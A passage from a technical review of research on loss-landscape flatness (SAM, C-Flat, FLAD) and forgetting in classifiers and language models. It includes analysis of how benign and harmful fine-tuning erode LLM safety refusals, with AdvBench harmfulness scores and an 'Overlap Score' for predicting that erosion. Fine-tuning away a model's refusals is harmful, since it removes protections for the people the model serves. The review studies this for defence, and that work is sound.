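| No slope, and the first gradient avoids them, but curvature couples the tasks | t⁴ | 16 times |

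Terms with lower powers of time dominate the loss of safety at the very start of training. In the two-weight example, the fourth-power loss is 0.00125 at time 0.1, and a safety slope of 0.05 along the direction of travel would add 0.005, four times as much. Plotting the loss of safety against early training time could distinguish linear from fourth-power growth, but Springer and colleagues didn't measure this.

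They didn't measure γ either, and say the second-order calculation takes too much computation. That is true of the full Hessian, but the coupling requires only the product Qg, which can be estimated from two gradients, one at the checkpoint and one a short distance away in the direction of the first. A step of SAM computes the same two gradients, so it should be feasible to check for curvature coupling in a particular model and dataset.

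### Damage without curvature coupling

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, show that harmless training can change unrelated behaviour without any acceleration. They study the case where a model is fine-tuned on a few examples and its weights barely move. Each example can push the weights only in directions that change the model's output on that example. If every move in these directions also changes the model's outputs on some other set of inputs, fitting the new examples must change those outputs too.

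Their lower bound on this spillover is proportional to γₒᵥ² times the average squared change in the outputs on the fine-tuning examples, where γₒᵥ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to a move in the available direction that affects them least. In their proof, they treat the movement that curvature adds outside the starting directions as a small error, whereas such movement causes all the damage in Springer and colleagues' theory.

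Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with linear regression and small networks, including one with a single attention layer. Spillover rose with the overlap between the two sets of inputs. Penalising movement away from the original weights reduced that movement substantially, but large overlaps still produced large spillover.

A small displacement therefore seems to offer poor protection, but applying the result to chat models requires care. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, and its definition of spillover includes any change in output, harmful or not. The guarantee also weakens as the number of examples grows, so it suits fine-tuning on 100 examples better than on the tens of thousands in Alpaca.

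Both theories rely on a quadratic formula for the effect of a given displacement of the weights, and that formula has strong support. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, used ½ΔᵀFΔ to predict the loss of alignment in LLaMA-3-8B across 30 tasks, and the predictions explained 99.1% of the variation in the actual loss. The paper also derives a quadratic law for how alignment erodes over successive rounds of adaptation. That result is compatible with a fourth-power law in the opening moments of a single run, but it isn't evidence for one.

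### What a flatter checkpoint would gain

If the fourth-power law holds, a flatter safety loss reduces the damage at any given time but only slightly extends how long training can run before the damage reaches a given level. In the two-weight example, halving the safety curvature lowers the loss at time 0.4 from 0.32 to 0.16, but the loss reaches 0.32 by about time 0.48, only 19% later. Doubling the training time would require cutting the curvature to a sixteenth. If the first gradient already has a component in the sensitive directions, the damage grows as t², and halving the curvature allows 41% more time.

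The damage also depends on the square of PQg, the unweighted coupling. If a new dataset doubles this coupling, the damage quadruples, which more than cancels the benefit of halving the safety curvature. Q and g depend on both the checkpoint, which the developer can choose, and the new data, which someone else chooses. Two equally flat checkpoints could therefore lose very different amounts of safety on the same task, and a single checkpoint could lose little on one task and a lot on another.

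This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that safety training lowers the measured curvature of the safety loss, because the loss can curve much more sharply in a few directions than in the rest and still curve less in those directions than it did before safety training.

When SAM is used during fine-tuning, it takes its gradient a distance ρ uphill, which adds a push of roughly −ρQg to the motion when g has length 1. This push opposes the acceleration that carries the weights into the sensitive directions. In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.05, y reaches 0.06 at time 0.4 instead of 0.08, and the loss of safety is 0.18 instead of 0.32. Before time 0.05, SAM makes the loss of safety slightly worse, because its push moves y away from zero in the other direction. Springer and colleagues don't analyse SAM, and a large model could behave differently, but the example shows how SAM could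 protect safety without making the aligned checkpoint flatter.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested part of their theory by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. Four had harmless content. Three of these were dialogue summaries from SamSum, 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 random school maths problems from GSM8K. The fourth, Alpaca Top 100, contained examples that earlier researchers had selected, using gradients, as likely to damage the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Of the remaining datasets, one contained risky financial advice, one contained bad medical advice, and Pure Bad contained 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

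Gemini-2.5-Flash rated each model's answers to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating, not the attack success rate (ASR).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
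| GSM8K Random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama was no more harmful after LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K than before. Under full fine-tuning, GSM8K did the most damage of the three ordinary datasets to Qwen and the least to Llama. This fits the idea that damage depends on how the task and checkpoint interact, but it would also fit many other theories.

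To predict the damage, they computed an Overlap Score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each weight matrix. This is the quadratic formula, without its factor of ½, applied to the compressed weight change. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated the bad-advice datasets and Pure Bad from the three ordinary datasets. It did not clearly separate Alpaca Top 100 from the ordinary datasets, even though Llama's harmfulness rose to 3.70 after training on Alpaca Top 100, slightly above the 3.65 it reached after bad medical advice.

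That exception matters a lot for benign fine-tuning. Advice that could hurt someone is harmful content, so the score mostly separated harmful data from harmless data. It failed on Alpaca Top 100, the only dataset with harmless content that did comparable damage to both models under full fine-tuning. It also put the maths problems in the low-overlap group, although they raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 from risky financial advice.

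Springer and colleagues suggest that either noise from the compression or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain the Alpaca result. The noise could be considerable, because compressing two vectors to 4,096 random combinations typically distorts their inner product by about 1/64 of the product of their lengths. If a weight change overlaps with the safety gradients by less than that, the score may mainly reflect how far the weights moved, since it isn't adjusted for that distance.

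With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect either that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original checkpoint's Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that predicting the damage under LoRA requires the coupling term, which they couldn't compute.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. Calculating it requires the finished weight change, so it can be used only after fine-tuning, when running the 520 test requests is also possible. The score also can't show whether the weights moved into the sensitive directions late in fine-tuning or from the first step, because both paths can end in the same displacement. The experiments didn't compare flatter and sharper versions of either checkpoint, so they can't show whether flattening the safety loss would have preserved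 more refusals.

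## Continual-learning experiments with small networks and classifiers

In theory, a flatter solution forgets less only if later training moves the weights along directions that have become flatter, and doesn't move them much further. The earliest tests of this come from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in sequence.

The standard design withholds the old data. A network trains on task 1, then on task 2 without seeing task 1 again, and so on. After the last of T tasks, researchers test it on all of them. Forgetting is the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over every task but the last. Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, also report learning accuracy, which is the accuracy on each task immediately after the network learns it. If each task's accuracy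 peaks at that moment, the averages obey

final accuracy = learning accuracy − (T − 1)/T × forgetting

In one five-task experiment, learning accuracy was 77.7% and forgetting was 16.7 points, which gives a final accuracy of 64.3%. A network can therefore finish with higher accuracy because it forgot less or because it learned the tasks better initially. Recent papers on flatness mostly report accuracy, so their gains may not come from reduced forgetting.

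Most of the benchmarks use images. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, using a different fixed order for each task, and Rotated MNIST turns the pictures by a different angle for each task. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 kinds of object into 20 tasks of five kinds each.

### Flattening with ordinary training settings

In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to reach flatter minima with three common training settings. Dropout switches off random units during training, a small batch size makes each gradient noisier, and a high initial learning rate makes it hard for the weights to settle in a narrow minimum. They also lowered the learning rate after each task so that later tasks would move the weights less. They called this regime "stable" and training without these techniques "plastic".

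After 20 tasks on Permuted MNIST, the stable network had an average accuracy of 80.1% and forgetting of 9 points, compared with 44.4% and 53 points for the plastic one. It was also more accurate than elastic weight consolidation (70.7%) and replay with one stored example per class per task (72.4%). But the stable network used its settings on every task, including a learning rate that fell by a fifth after each one, so by the twentieth task the rate was about 1.4% of its starting value. The lower learning rate probably caused some of the reduction in forgetting, regardless of the curvature of the old solutions.

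A smaller experiment separates the effects of the training regimes used for the old and new tasks. The network learned two permuted tasks, each under either regime, with five runs for each of the four combinations.

| First task | Second task | Forgetting | Largest eigenvalue after first task | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 | 2.19 | 73.1 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 | 2.21 | 174.4 |
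| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 | 7.72 | 74.7 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 | 7.73 | 178.4 |

Using the stable regime on only the first task cut forgetting by 75% compared with using the plastic regime on both tasks. The weights moved almost as far in both cases, so a smaller change in the weights can't explain the difference. Using the stable regime on only the second task cut forgetting by 36%. The first setup resembles a developer flattening a checkpoint that someone else then fine-tunes in the ordinary way, while the second is closer to a customer choosing gentler fine-tuning.

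These results support the flat-checkpoint idea, but they fit the quadratic formula poorly. Under the formula, 3.5 times the curvature should cause 3.5 times as much forgetting, but forgetting rose about fourfold with a plastic second task and nearly eightfold with a stable one. Moving the weights 2.4 times as far should multiply forgetting by 5.7, but it rose only threefold after a stable first task and 1.6-fold after a plastic one. Part of the mismatch may come from the units, because Mirzadeh and colleagues define forgetting as a rise in loss but don't give a unit for these figures, which look more like percentage points of accuracy.

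The first task's training regime also changed more than curvature. Dropout encourages a network to learn redundant features and keeps its weights small, and either effect could protect an old task. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques may reduce forgetting for reasons other than flatness. So the experiment shows that how a network learns a task can protect that task through later, ordinary training, but it doesn't isolate flatness as the cause.

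Sharpness and forgetting may be linked even when the weights move too far for the bound on forgetting to be useful. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) examined networks under μP, a way of setting initial weights and learning rates as networks get wider. The weights of these networks can move that far, but sharpness and forgetting were still clearly correlated.

The stable regime can also reduce learning. Mehta and colleagues applied it to a pretrained image classifier on five tasks of ten object classes each. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced forgetting from 7.1 to 5.2 points, but it also lowered learning accuracy from 93.4% to 89.2% and final average accuracy from 86.3% to 84.1%.

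### Pretrained networks and SAM

Mehta and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether pretraining reduces forgetting. They used the image classifier ResNet-18 and several small language models, including DistilBERT. For the image experiments, they removed 267 classes from the pretraining data so that it wouldn't overlap with the later tasks. Pretrained networks forgot less than randomly initialised ones on every benchmark.

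They also found pretrained networks to be flatter. Their measure was the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, searched along 100 random directions and scaled by the loss. But the changes in sharpness and forgetting don't match in size:

- On five image datasets, pretraining cut sharpness from 2.1 to 0.1, but forgetting fell by only a quarter, from 51.5 to 38.3 points.
- On five text datasets, sharpness fell by only 13% at the smaller of two box sizes and 40% at the larger, but forgetting fell by more than half, from 36.7 to 16.7 points.

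Pretraining also gives a network useful features, which could reduce forgetting on their own. SAM tests the effect of flatness more directly because it changes the optimiser but not the starting weights. The table compares results with and without SAM for ordinary fine-tuning that uses no stored examples.

| Tasks and starting weights | Forgetting | Final accuracy | Learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
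| 5 image datasets, random | 51.5 → 40.6 | 33.7 → 47.6 | 85.2 → 88.2 |
| 5 image datasets, pretrained | 38.3 → 25.6 | 57.2 → 70.4 | 95.5 → 96.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100, pretrained | 13.8 → 8.6 | 82.0 → 88.3 | 95.8 → 96.9 |
| 5 text datasets, random DistilBERT | 36.7 → 34.3 | 44.3 → 46.0 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
| 5 text datasets, pretrained DistilBERT | 16.7 → 13.9 | 64.3 → 66.4 | 77.7 → 77.6 |
| 15 text datasets, pretrained RoBERTa-base | 21.0 → 15.4 | 55.5 → 57.8 | 75.1 → 72.1 |

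The image results are good evidence that SAM reduces forgetting, because the networks forgot less while learning each task slightly better. The gains on text are smaller and less certain. DistilBERT's forgetting varied a lot with task order, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points without SAM and 3.5 with it. RoBERTa, another small language model, forgot 5.6 points less with SAM but also learned 3 points less, so its final accuracy rose by only 2.3 points.

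It isn't clear that flatness caused these gains. In randomly initialised image networks, SAM lowered measured sharpness from 2.1 to 0.7 on the five datasets. In pretrained ones, SAM cut forgetting by a third, but sharpness stayed at 0.1, or rose slightly from 0.2 to 0.3 when measured over a larger box. One explanation is that sharpness was measured along 100 random directions, which can easily miss the few steep ones that later training uses. Another is that SAM changed how far, or in which direction, the weights moved. Chat models are also pretrained, so the mechanism is least clear in the networks most like them.

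Because these runs used SAM for every task, they also can't separate the effect of a flat old solution from the effect of gentler new training. Mehta and colleagues came closer to separating the two by comparing flat and sharp starting points. They pretrained classifiers on photographs of house numbers, using either SAM or an optimiser that tends to find sharp solutions. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 339 for the flat classifiers and 1,417 for the sharp ones, with nearly equal accuracy. Each classifier then learned five tasks made from MNIST digits.

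| Starting point | Forgetting, ordinary optimiser | Forgetting, SAM on the digit tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Flat | 4.3 | 2.0 |

The flat start reduced forgetting of the digit tasks, which the network learned after pretraining, though results varied widely across the 25 task sequences. Mehta and colleagues didn't report how much the network forgot about house numbers, the task whose loss SAM had flattened. The equivalent result in a chat model would be that starting from a flat checkpoint helps the model retain what it learned in a customer's first round of fine-tuning during a second round. That would be little evidence about whether the model keeps its refusals.

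### C-Flat and its successors

SAM minimises the highest loss within a fixed distance of the current weights, which depends on the height of the valley floor as well as its curvature. With a radius of 0.1, a narrow valley with a floor at 0.1 and a curvature of 100 has a highest nearby loss of 0.6. This is slightly lower than the 0.705 for a wide valley with a floor at 0.7 and a curvature of 1, so minimising the SAM objective favours the narrow valley.

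*Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a second penalty, proportional to the steepest gradient within the radius. With a weight of 0.2 on this penalty, the narrow valley in the example scores 0.8 and the wide one about 0.707, so the wide valley now has the lower score. Each step takes four backward passes instead of SAM's two.

Researchers tested C-Flat in class-incremental learning, where a network must distinguish all the classes it has seen without being told which task an image came from. They added it to seven existing methods on CIFAR-100 and two image collections drawn from ImageNet. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. In a separate comparison of optimisers, C-Flat beat SAM by 1.9 points.

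C-Flat reduced curvature much more than it improved accuracy. With one method on CIFAR-100, it cut the largest Hessian eigenvalue late in training from 21.1 to 6.3, while average accuracy rose from 69.82% to 69.94%. Bian and colleagues also plot lower forgetting of old tasks with C-Flat, but most of their evidence is about accuracy. For the three methods where they report old and new classes separately, accuracy improved on both, and new classes gained more in two of the three.

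*C-Flat++* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation the method needs. It takes a C-Flat step only when the squared gradient exceeds a running threshold, which happened in roughly a quarter to a third of steps, and otherwise takes an ordinary step. The experiments added a dataset of bird species and another broad image benchmark. C-Flat++ gained between 0.7 and 1.4 points of average accuracy over ordinary training, and the paper's comparison with other optimisers implies a gain of about 1.6 points over SAM.

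In *Beyond Sharpness* (January 2026), Chen, Gong and colleagues changed the direction of SAM's uphill step. The gradient from one batch combines a direction shared by the whole dataset with noise specific to that batch. Their method, FLAD, estimates the shared part from a moving average of past gradients, subtracts it and steps along what remains. It does the same for C-Flat's extra penalty. They argue that penalising the shared direction interferes with learning.

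Chen and colleagues tested FLAD with six methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Across the 24 comparisons, its accuracy over the whole sequence of tasks averaged about 0.7 points higher than SAM's. Each result comes from three runs, and on CIFAR-10 the standard deviations range from about 1 to 7 points, so many of the individual differences could be noise. They report no measure of forgetting.

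Their results also cast doubt on C-Flat's advantage over SAM. C-Flat beat SAM in only 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the average difference was close to zero. The comparisons with ordinary training are harder to interpret, because those runs used stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and lasted 200 passes through the data instead of 170.

### When flatter training did not reduce forgetting

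The clearest negative result comes from the C-Flat++ paper itself, in which Li and colleagues found that C-Flat led to more forgetting than the baseline in four of seven scenarios. They attribute this to C-Flat's higher starting accuracy. For example, a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 75% has forgotten more than one that falls from 80% to 70%, but it is still more accurate.

That is a fair defence of C-Flat as a way to train classifiers, but it means that much of the benefit comes from better learning. With WA, a method that corrects a classifier's bias towards new classes, C-Flat raised accuracy on the newest classes from 56.6% to 69.4%, while accuracy on old classes fell from 51.5% to 51.3%. With another method, MEMO, it raised accuracy on old classes from 56.6% to 59.4%. Mehta and colleagues found that adding SAM to replay on a pretrained text classifier slightly increased forgetting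 on one benchmark, from 7.3 to 7.8 points.

Flat regions may also be too small to contain the later training. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Few-Shot Learning by Finding Flat Minima* (2021) describes a method that first searches for a flat region, then keeps the weights inside it while the network learns new classes from a few examples. Requiring a wider region significantly lowered accuracy on the original classes, even before the network learned any new ones. This suggests that a good solution may not have a large flat region around it. Benign fine-tuning does not confine the weights this way, so they could leave whatever flat region the developer created.

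SAM may also flatten the loss in the wrong directions. It steps along the gradient of the current data, while forgetting depends on where the next task pushes the weights. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) argues that SAM's step is therefore an unreliable estimate of future forgetting, and replaces it with a step along gradients from other tasks. Developers face the same problem because they don't know what customers will fine-tune on.

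### How refusal differs from these tasks

The C-Flat and FLAD experiments mostly involve some form of replay. In the C-Flat++ experiments, every method could keep 10 or 20 images per class from earlier tasks, so the optimiser was flattening a loss that included those images. Ordinary benign fine-tuning data contain no refusals, so the optimiser cannot flatten the loss on refusals in the same way. The two-task experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues and the plain fine-tuning runs by Mehta and colleagues are closer to benign fine-tuning.

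However, Mehta and colleagues supplied a task label with every example, so their networks did not have to identify which task an input belonged to. A chat model gets no label marking a request as harmful. It could still be able to refuse but comply because it treats the request as an ordinary instruction. Class-incremental learning involves similar confusion between old and new tasks, and the evidence that flatness reduces forgetting is weaker in that setting.

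The networks also learned the old tasks from many examples, about 279,000 per task in one of the text benchmarks. Safety training may mainly change the first few tokens of an answer, so refusal could depend on a shallower change to the model than the old tasks did and be easier to undo.

These benchmarks also lack a new task that works directly against the old one, whereas benign fine-tuning may work directly against refusal if it teaches a general habit of complying. Learning to classify digits with shuffled pixels, for example, doesn't reward the network for getting the original digits wrong.

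## Experiments on how language models keep general abilities

Language models learn a wide range of abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning on one narrow subject can damage many of them. Two studies have tried to limit this damage with SAM. In 2024, Li and colleagues used SAM while fine-tuning Llama-2 models. In May 2026, Watts and colleagues used it during pretraining, then fine-tuned the models as usual. Both found less forgetting, but neither tested whether the models refused harmful requests.

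### SAM during the later fine-tuning

Li and colleagues used Alpaca to train base models, which have had no safety training, to follow instructions. They then trained each model, with or without SAM, on a second dataset, which was ShareGPT (conversations with ChatGPT), Open-Platypus (about 25,000 reasoning problems) or MetaMathQA (maths problems). The tests covered academic knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning and school science, and the table shows the average of the four scores.

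| Model | Second dataset | After Alpaca | After second dataset, no SAM | After second dataset, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ShareGPT | 51.92 | 45.84 | 51.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | Open-Platypus | 51.92 | 45.22 | 52.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | MetaMathQA | 51.92 | 45.12 | 48.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | Open-Platypus | 61.54 | 52.21 | 61.99 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Open-Platypus | 31.68 | 31.86 | 31.64 |

SAM prevented almost all the forgetting on ShareGPT and Open-Platypus in the Llama-2 models, and a little over half of it on MetaMathQA. It made no real difference to TinyLlama, but that model had almost nothing to forget. Before the second round of training, TinyLlama scored 23% on MMLU, a broad academic exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. The TinyLlama result doesn't show whether SAM works in small models.

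In their main comparison, Li and colleagues equalised the computation by giving the ordinary runs two passes through the second dataset and the SAM runs one. The ordinary runs therefore made twice as many updates, but an experiment in the appendix rules this out as the cause of their extra forgetting. With one pass and no SAM, the 7B model scored 45.39 after ShareGPT, 45.05 after Open-Platypus and 45.65 after MetaMathQA, almost the same as after two passes.

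A more serious problem is that they didn't compare models that had learned the second dataset equally well, so SAM might have reduced forgetting partly by reducing learning. To check this, they tested the Open-Platypus models on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which measure common sense and truthfulness. The SAM model scored slightly higher on both. Its HellaSwag score had risen from 65.0 after Alpaca to 73.5, so training with SAM did change the model. But neither test measures how well a model solves problems like those in Open-Platypus, and the paper doesn't report the loss on unseen examples from the second dataset.

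Moving the weights less may explain much of SAM's benefit. Li and colleagues also tested Wise-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning and so pulls them part of the way back to where they started. After fine-tuning on Open-Platypus, Wise-FT scored 51.04, an improvement 83% as large as SAM's. Keeping the weights closer to their starting point was therefore enough to get most of SAM's benefit. SAM may also have kept the weights closer, but Li and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved. They describe SAM as complementary to Wise-FT and replay, although SAM alone (52.23) scored slightly higher than SAM with Wise-FT (52.01) or with replay (51.11).

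Some of the lower scores may also come from a change in how the models answered questions rather than from lost knowledge. On a two-choice test about pronouns, the 7B model scored 60.67% after training on Alpaca but exactly 50.00% in all six runs without SAM, as it would if it gave the same answer every time.

### Whether sharper models had forgotten more

Li and colleagues also reported a direct link between sharpness and forgetting. They computed three measures of sharpness on a two-dimensional slice of the loss around each of three versions of Llama-2-7B. One version was fine-tuned only on Alpaca. The other two were fine-tuned on Alpaca and then on either Open-Platypus or Auto-Wiki, a text-simplification dataset.

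| Training | MMLU | Surface curvature | Average gradient | Mean absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca only | 40.53 | 52.87 | 105.37 | 65.53 |
| Alpaca, then Open-Platypus | 33.46 | 52.98 | 106.41 | 68.91 |
| Alpaca, then Auto-Wiki | 23.31 | 53.77 | 111.03 | 70.71 |

All three measures rank the models in the order the theory predicts, but this is weak evidence because, with only three models, a measure unrelated to forgetting would produce that order one time in six. The differences are also small. Surface curvature rose by only 0.2% between the first two models, while MMLU fell by 7 points.

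The timing of the measurements is a bigger problem. Both further-trained models started from the same Alpaca checkpoint, so they had the same sharpness before the second round of training. A difference in initial flatness therefore can't explain why one forgot more than the other. Li and colleagues also don't report sharpness for the models they trained with SAM, so their results don't show that SAM led to flatter minima.

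*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence of a correlation. It compares eight checkpoints fine-tuned with either AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, or Muon, a newer one. The trace of the Hessian had a rank correlation of −0.71 with scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, so flatter models tended to score higher. The correlation between fine-tuning loss and IFEval scores was only −0.36.

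When the same study varied the number of passes through the data, the correlation between sharpness and IFEval score was much weaker, at −0.19. Sharper models also did better on the new task, with a correlation of 0.34, as one would expect if some of the flatter models had kept more of their general ability because they had learned less.

### The learning–forgetting frontier

Watts and colleagues designed their comparison to separate less forgetting from less learning. A single fine-tuned checkpoint can't do this, as an invented example shows:

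| Starting model | Fine-tuning rate | Loss on new task | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | high | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| A | low | 1.2 | 0.2 |

At the high learning rate, B forgets less than A but also learns less. With a lower rate, A reaches the same loss on the new task as B and forgets less. Comparing the models only at the high rate would have wrongly favoured B.

Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each pretrained model at many learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.01. For every run, they recorded the loss on unseen examples from the new task and on unseen pretraining text. The frontier consists of the runs that no other run from the same starting model beats on both losses.

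To compare many models with a single number, they used a common target:

1. Find the lowest new-task loss that each starting model reaches at any setting.
2. Take the highest of these as the target, so that every model can reach it.
3. Among each model's runs that meet the target, report the lowest pretraining loss.

The frontier shows what a careful trainer could achieve. A customer who measures only success on the new task will tend to choose the settings that minimise the new loss, and forgetting is greatest at that end of the frontier. The gain for such a customer might be larger or smaller than the gain at some middle level of learning.

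### Flatter pretraining in small models

Watts and colleagues used either AdamW or SAM to pretrain models with 20 million, 60 million and 150 million weights on between 4 billion and 192 billion tokens of web text. They did all the fine-tuning with AdamW, so only the starting checkpoints differed. The five fine-tuning datasets covered code, two kinds of maths, general instructions and music.

SAM improved the frontier at every model size and on all five datasets. The largest gain came from a 60M-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of code. At the same loss on code, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model, an 80% smaller increase. Gains were smallest on Tülu-3, a collection of general instructions and answers. Watts and colleagues think this is because it resembles the pretraining text.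 Alpaca and Dolly, which Qi and colleagues used to show the loss of refusals, are much more like Tülu-3 than code.

SAM often gave a slightly worse pretraining loss than AdamW after the same number of tokens. Less thoroughly trained models tend to forget less, so SAM might have worked only by slowing training down. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared 60M models with the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. Once the pretraining loss of the AdamW models fell to around 3.43, further pretraining made them forget more on three of the datasets, a reversal that the SAM models did not show.

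Two changes to pretraining that take less computation than SAM also reduced forgetting. One was a higher peak learning rate. Forgetting kept decreasing up to the highest rate tested, 0.003, which was ten times the rate that gave the best pretraining loss. The other was a shorter annealing period, the stretch at the end of training when the learning rate gradually falls. Annealing for 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but annealing for 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting. Using SAM only during annealing kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to the computation instead of 100%.

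They also report that SAM's advantage grows as pretraining gets longer, but part of that growth may come from falling learning rates. They chose the rate for each length of training based on AdamW's pretraining loss and used the same rate for SAM. For the 60M models, it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion, and lower peak rates made models more fragile in their experiments. The 80% figure compares SAM with AdamW at the lowest of these rates, so a higher rate might have achieved some of the gain without SAM.

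### A model with a billion weights

Watts and colleagues then tried the method on OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. In a stage called mid-training, they trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the model's original recipe. This stage is about 1% of the total training, so doubling its compute adds little. The resulting models scored almost the same on ten general benchmarks, averaging 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without it.

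They fine-tuned both models on four datasets, chose settings that gave the same new-task loss, and measured forgetting as the drop in the benchmark average. They also tested 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with much less precision. Quantization changes the weights, so it can damage old abilities even though it involves no new task.

| Change to the model | Reduction in benchmark loss with SAM |
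|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 | 35% |
| 4-bit quantization | 40% |

These figures slightly understate SAM's benefit, because Watts and colleagues measured both models' losses from the ordinary model's higher starting score. However, they report only one mid-training run for each optimiser, so it is unclear how much the percentages would vary between runs.

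The paper is inconsistent about the fourth dataset, MusicPile. According to its results section, the SAM model was more robust on all four datasets, but according to its conclusion, SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The appendix shows the MusicPile frontier only as a plot, without the numbers needed to tell which is right. The conclusion is probably right, because it names MusicPile as an exception and the paper gives percentages only for the other three datasets. If so, MusicPile showed some of the largest gains in the small models but none at a billion weights, so the small-model results don't reliably predict which kinds of fine-tuning will benefit in larger models.

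The quantization result depends heavily on one benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ordinary model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the two quantized models' averages. Without it, SAM would reduce the damage from quantization by about 17% instead of 40%. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the SAM model lost more than the ordinary one, 2.7 points against 2.0.

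### Whether curvature explains the benefit

Watts and colleagues tested the quadratic formula for forgetting, ½ΔᵀHΔ, in 60M-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder. For each run, they put the actual displacement Δ into the formula and compared the result with the rise in pretraining loss.

The formula usually overestimated the damage. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and became steadily less accurate as the rate rose, presumably because the weights moved further. It was also more accurate for models with shorter pretraining or a higher peak pretraining learning rate, and more accurate for SAM than for AdamW.

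An overestimate is less worrying than an underestimate, because it means the loss did not rise more steeply further from the checkpoint. Lowering ½ΔᵀHΔ therefore lowered an approximate upper bound on the damage. But because the formula overestimates the damage more for AdamW than for SAM, it will also tend to overestimate how much SAM helps.

Watts and colleagues also measured directional curvature along the displacement, at one fine-tuning learning rate. The curvature rose with the length of pretraining in both kinds of model, but with SAM it rose more slowly and was lower at every length they tested. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining also lowered it.

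They conclude that SAM helps because it flattens the loss, not because it shortens the displacement. The measurements support the claim about flattening. The claim about displacement is plausible, because AdamW adjusts its steps so that the same learning rate tends to produce steps of similar size, but the paper doesn't report how far the weights moved. Directional curvature also depends on both the checkpoint and the fine-tuning run, as Watts and colleagues point out, so two models may differ partly because their weights moved in different directions.

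This is still much better evidence for the flatness explanation than the classifier experiments, because those mostly measured sharpness in random directions or by the largest eigenvalue. But it comes from one small model size and one dataset, and it concerns the loss on web text, not on refusals.

### Why longer pretraining can make models fragile

The idea of flattening a model during pretraining came from an earlier finding that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. Jacob Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) called this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations that can be used to train a helpful assistant. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it scored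 up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. They did not see the effect in OLMo-7B, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, they pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million weights for different lengths of time, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining therefore gives a model more ability but also makes that ability easier to damage. Past a certain point, the added fragility can outweigh the gain in ability.

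A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can sometimes compensate, but it may also keep the model from learning the new task well. Jacob Springer and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how quickly the best learning rate for fine-tuning fell as pretraining got longer. Both old and new abilities could keep improving if it fell quickly, but both could get worse if it hardly changed.

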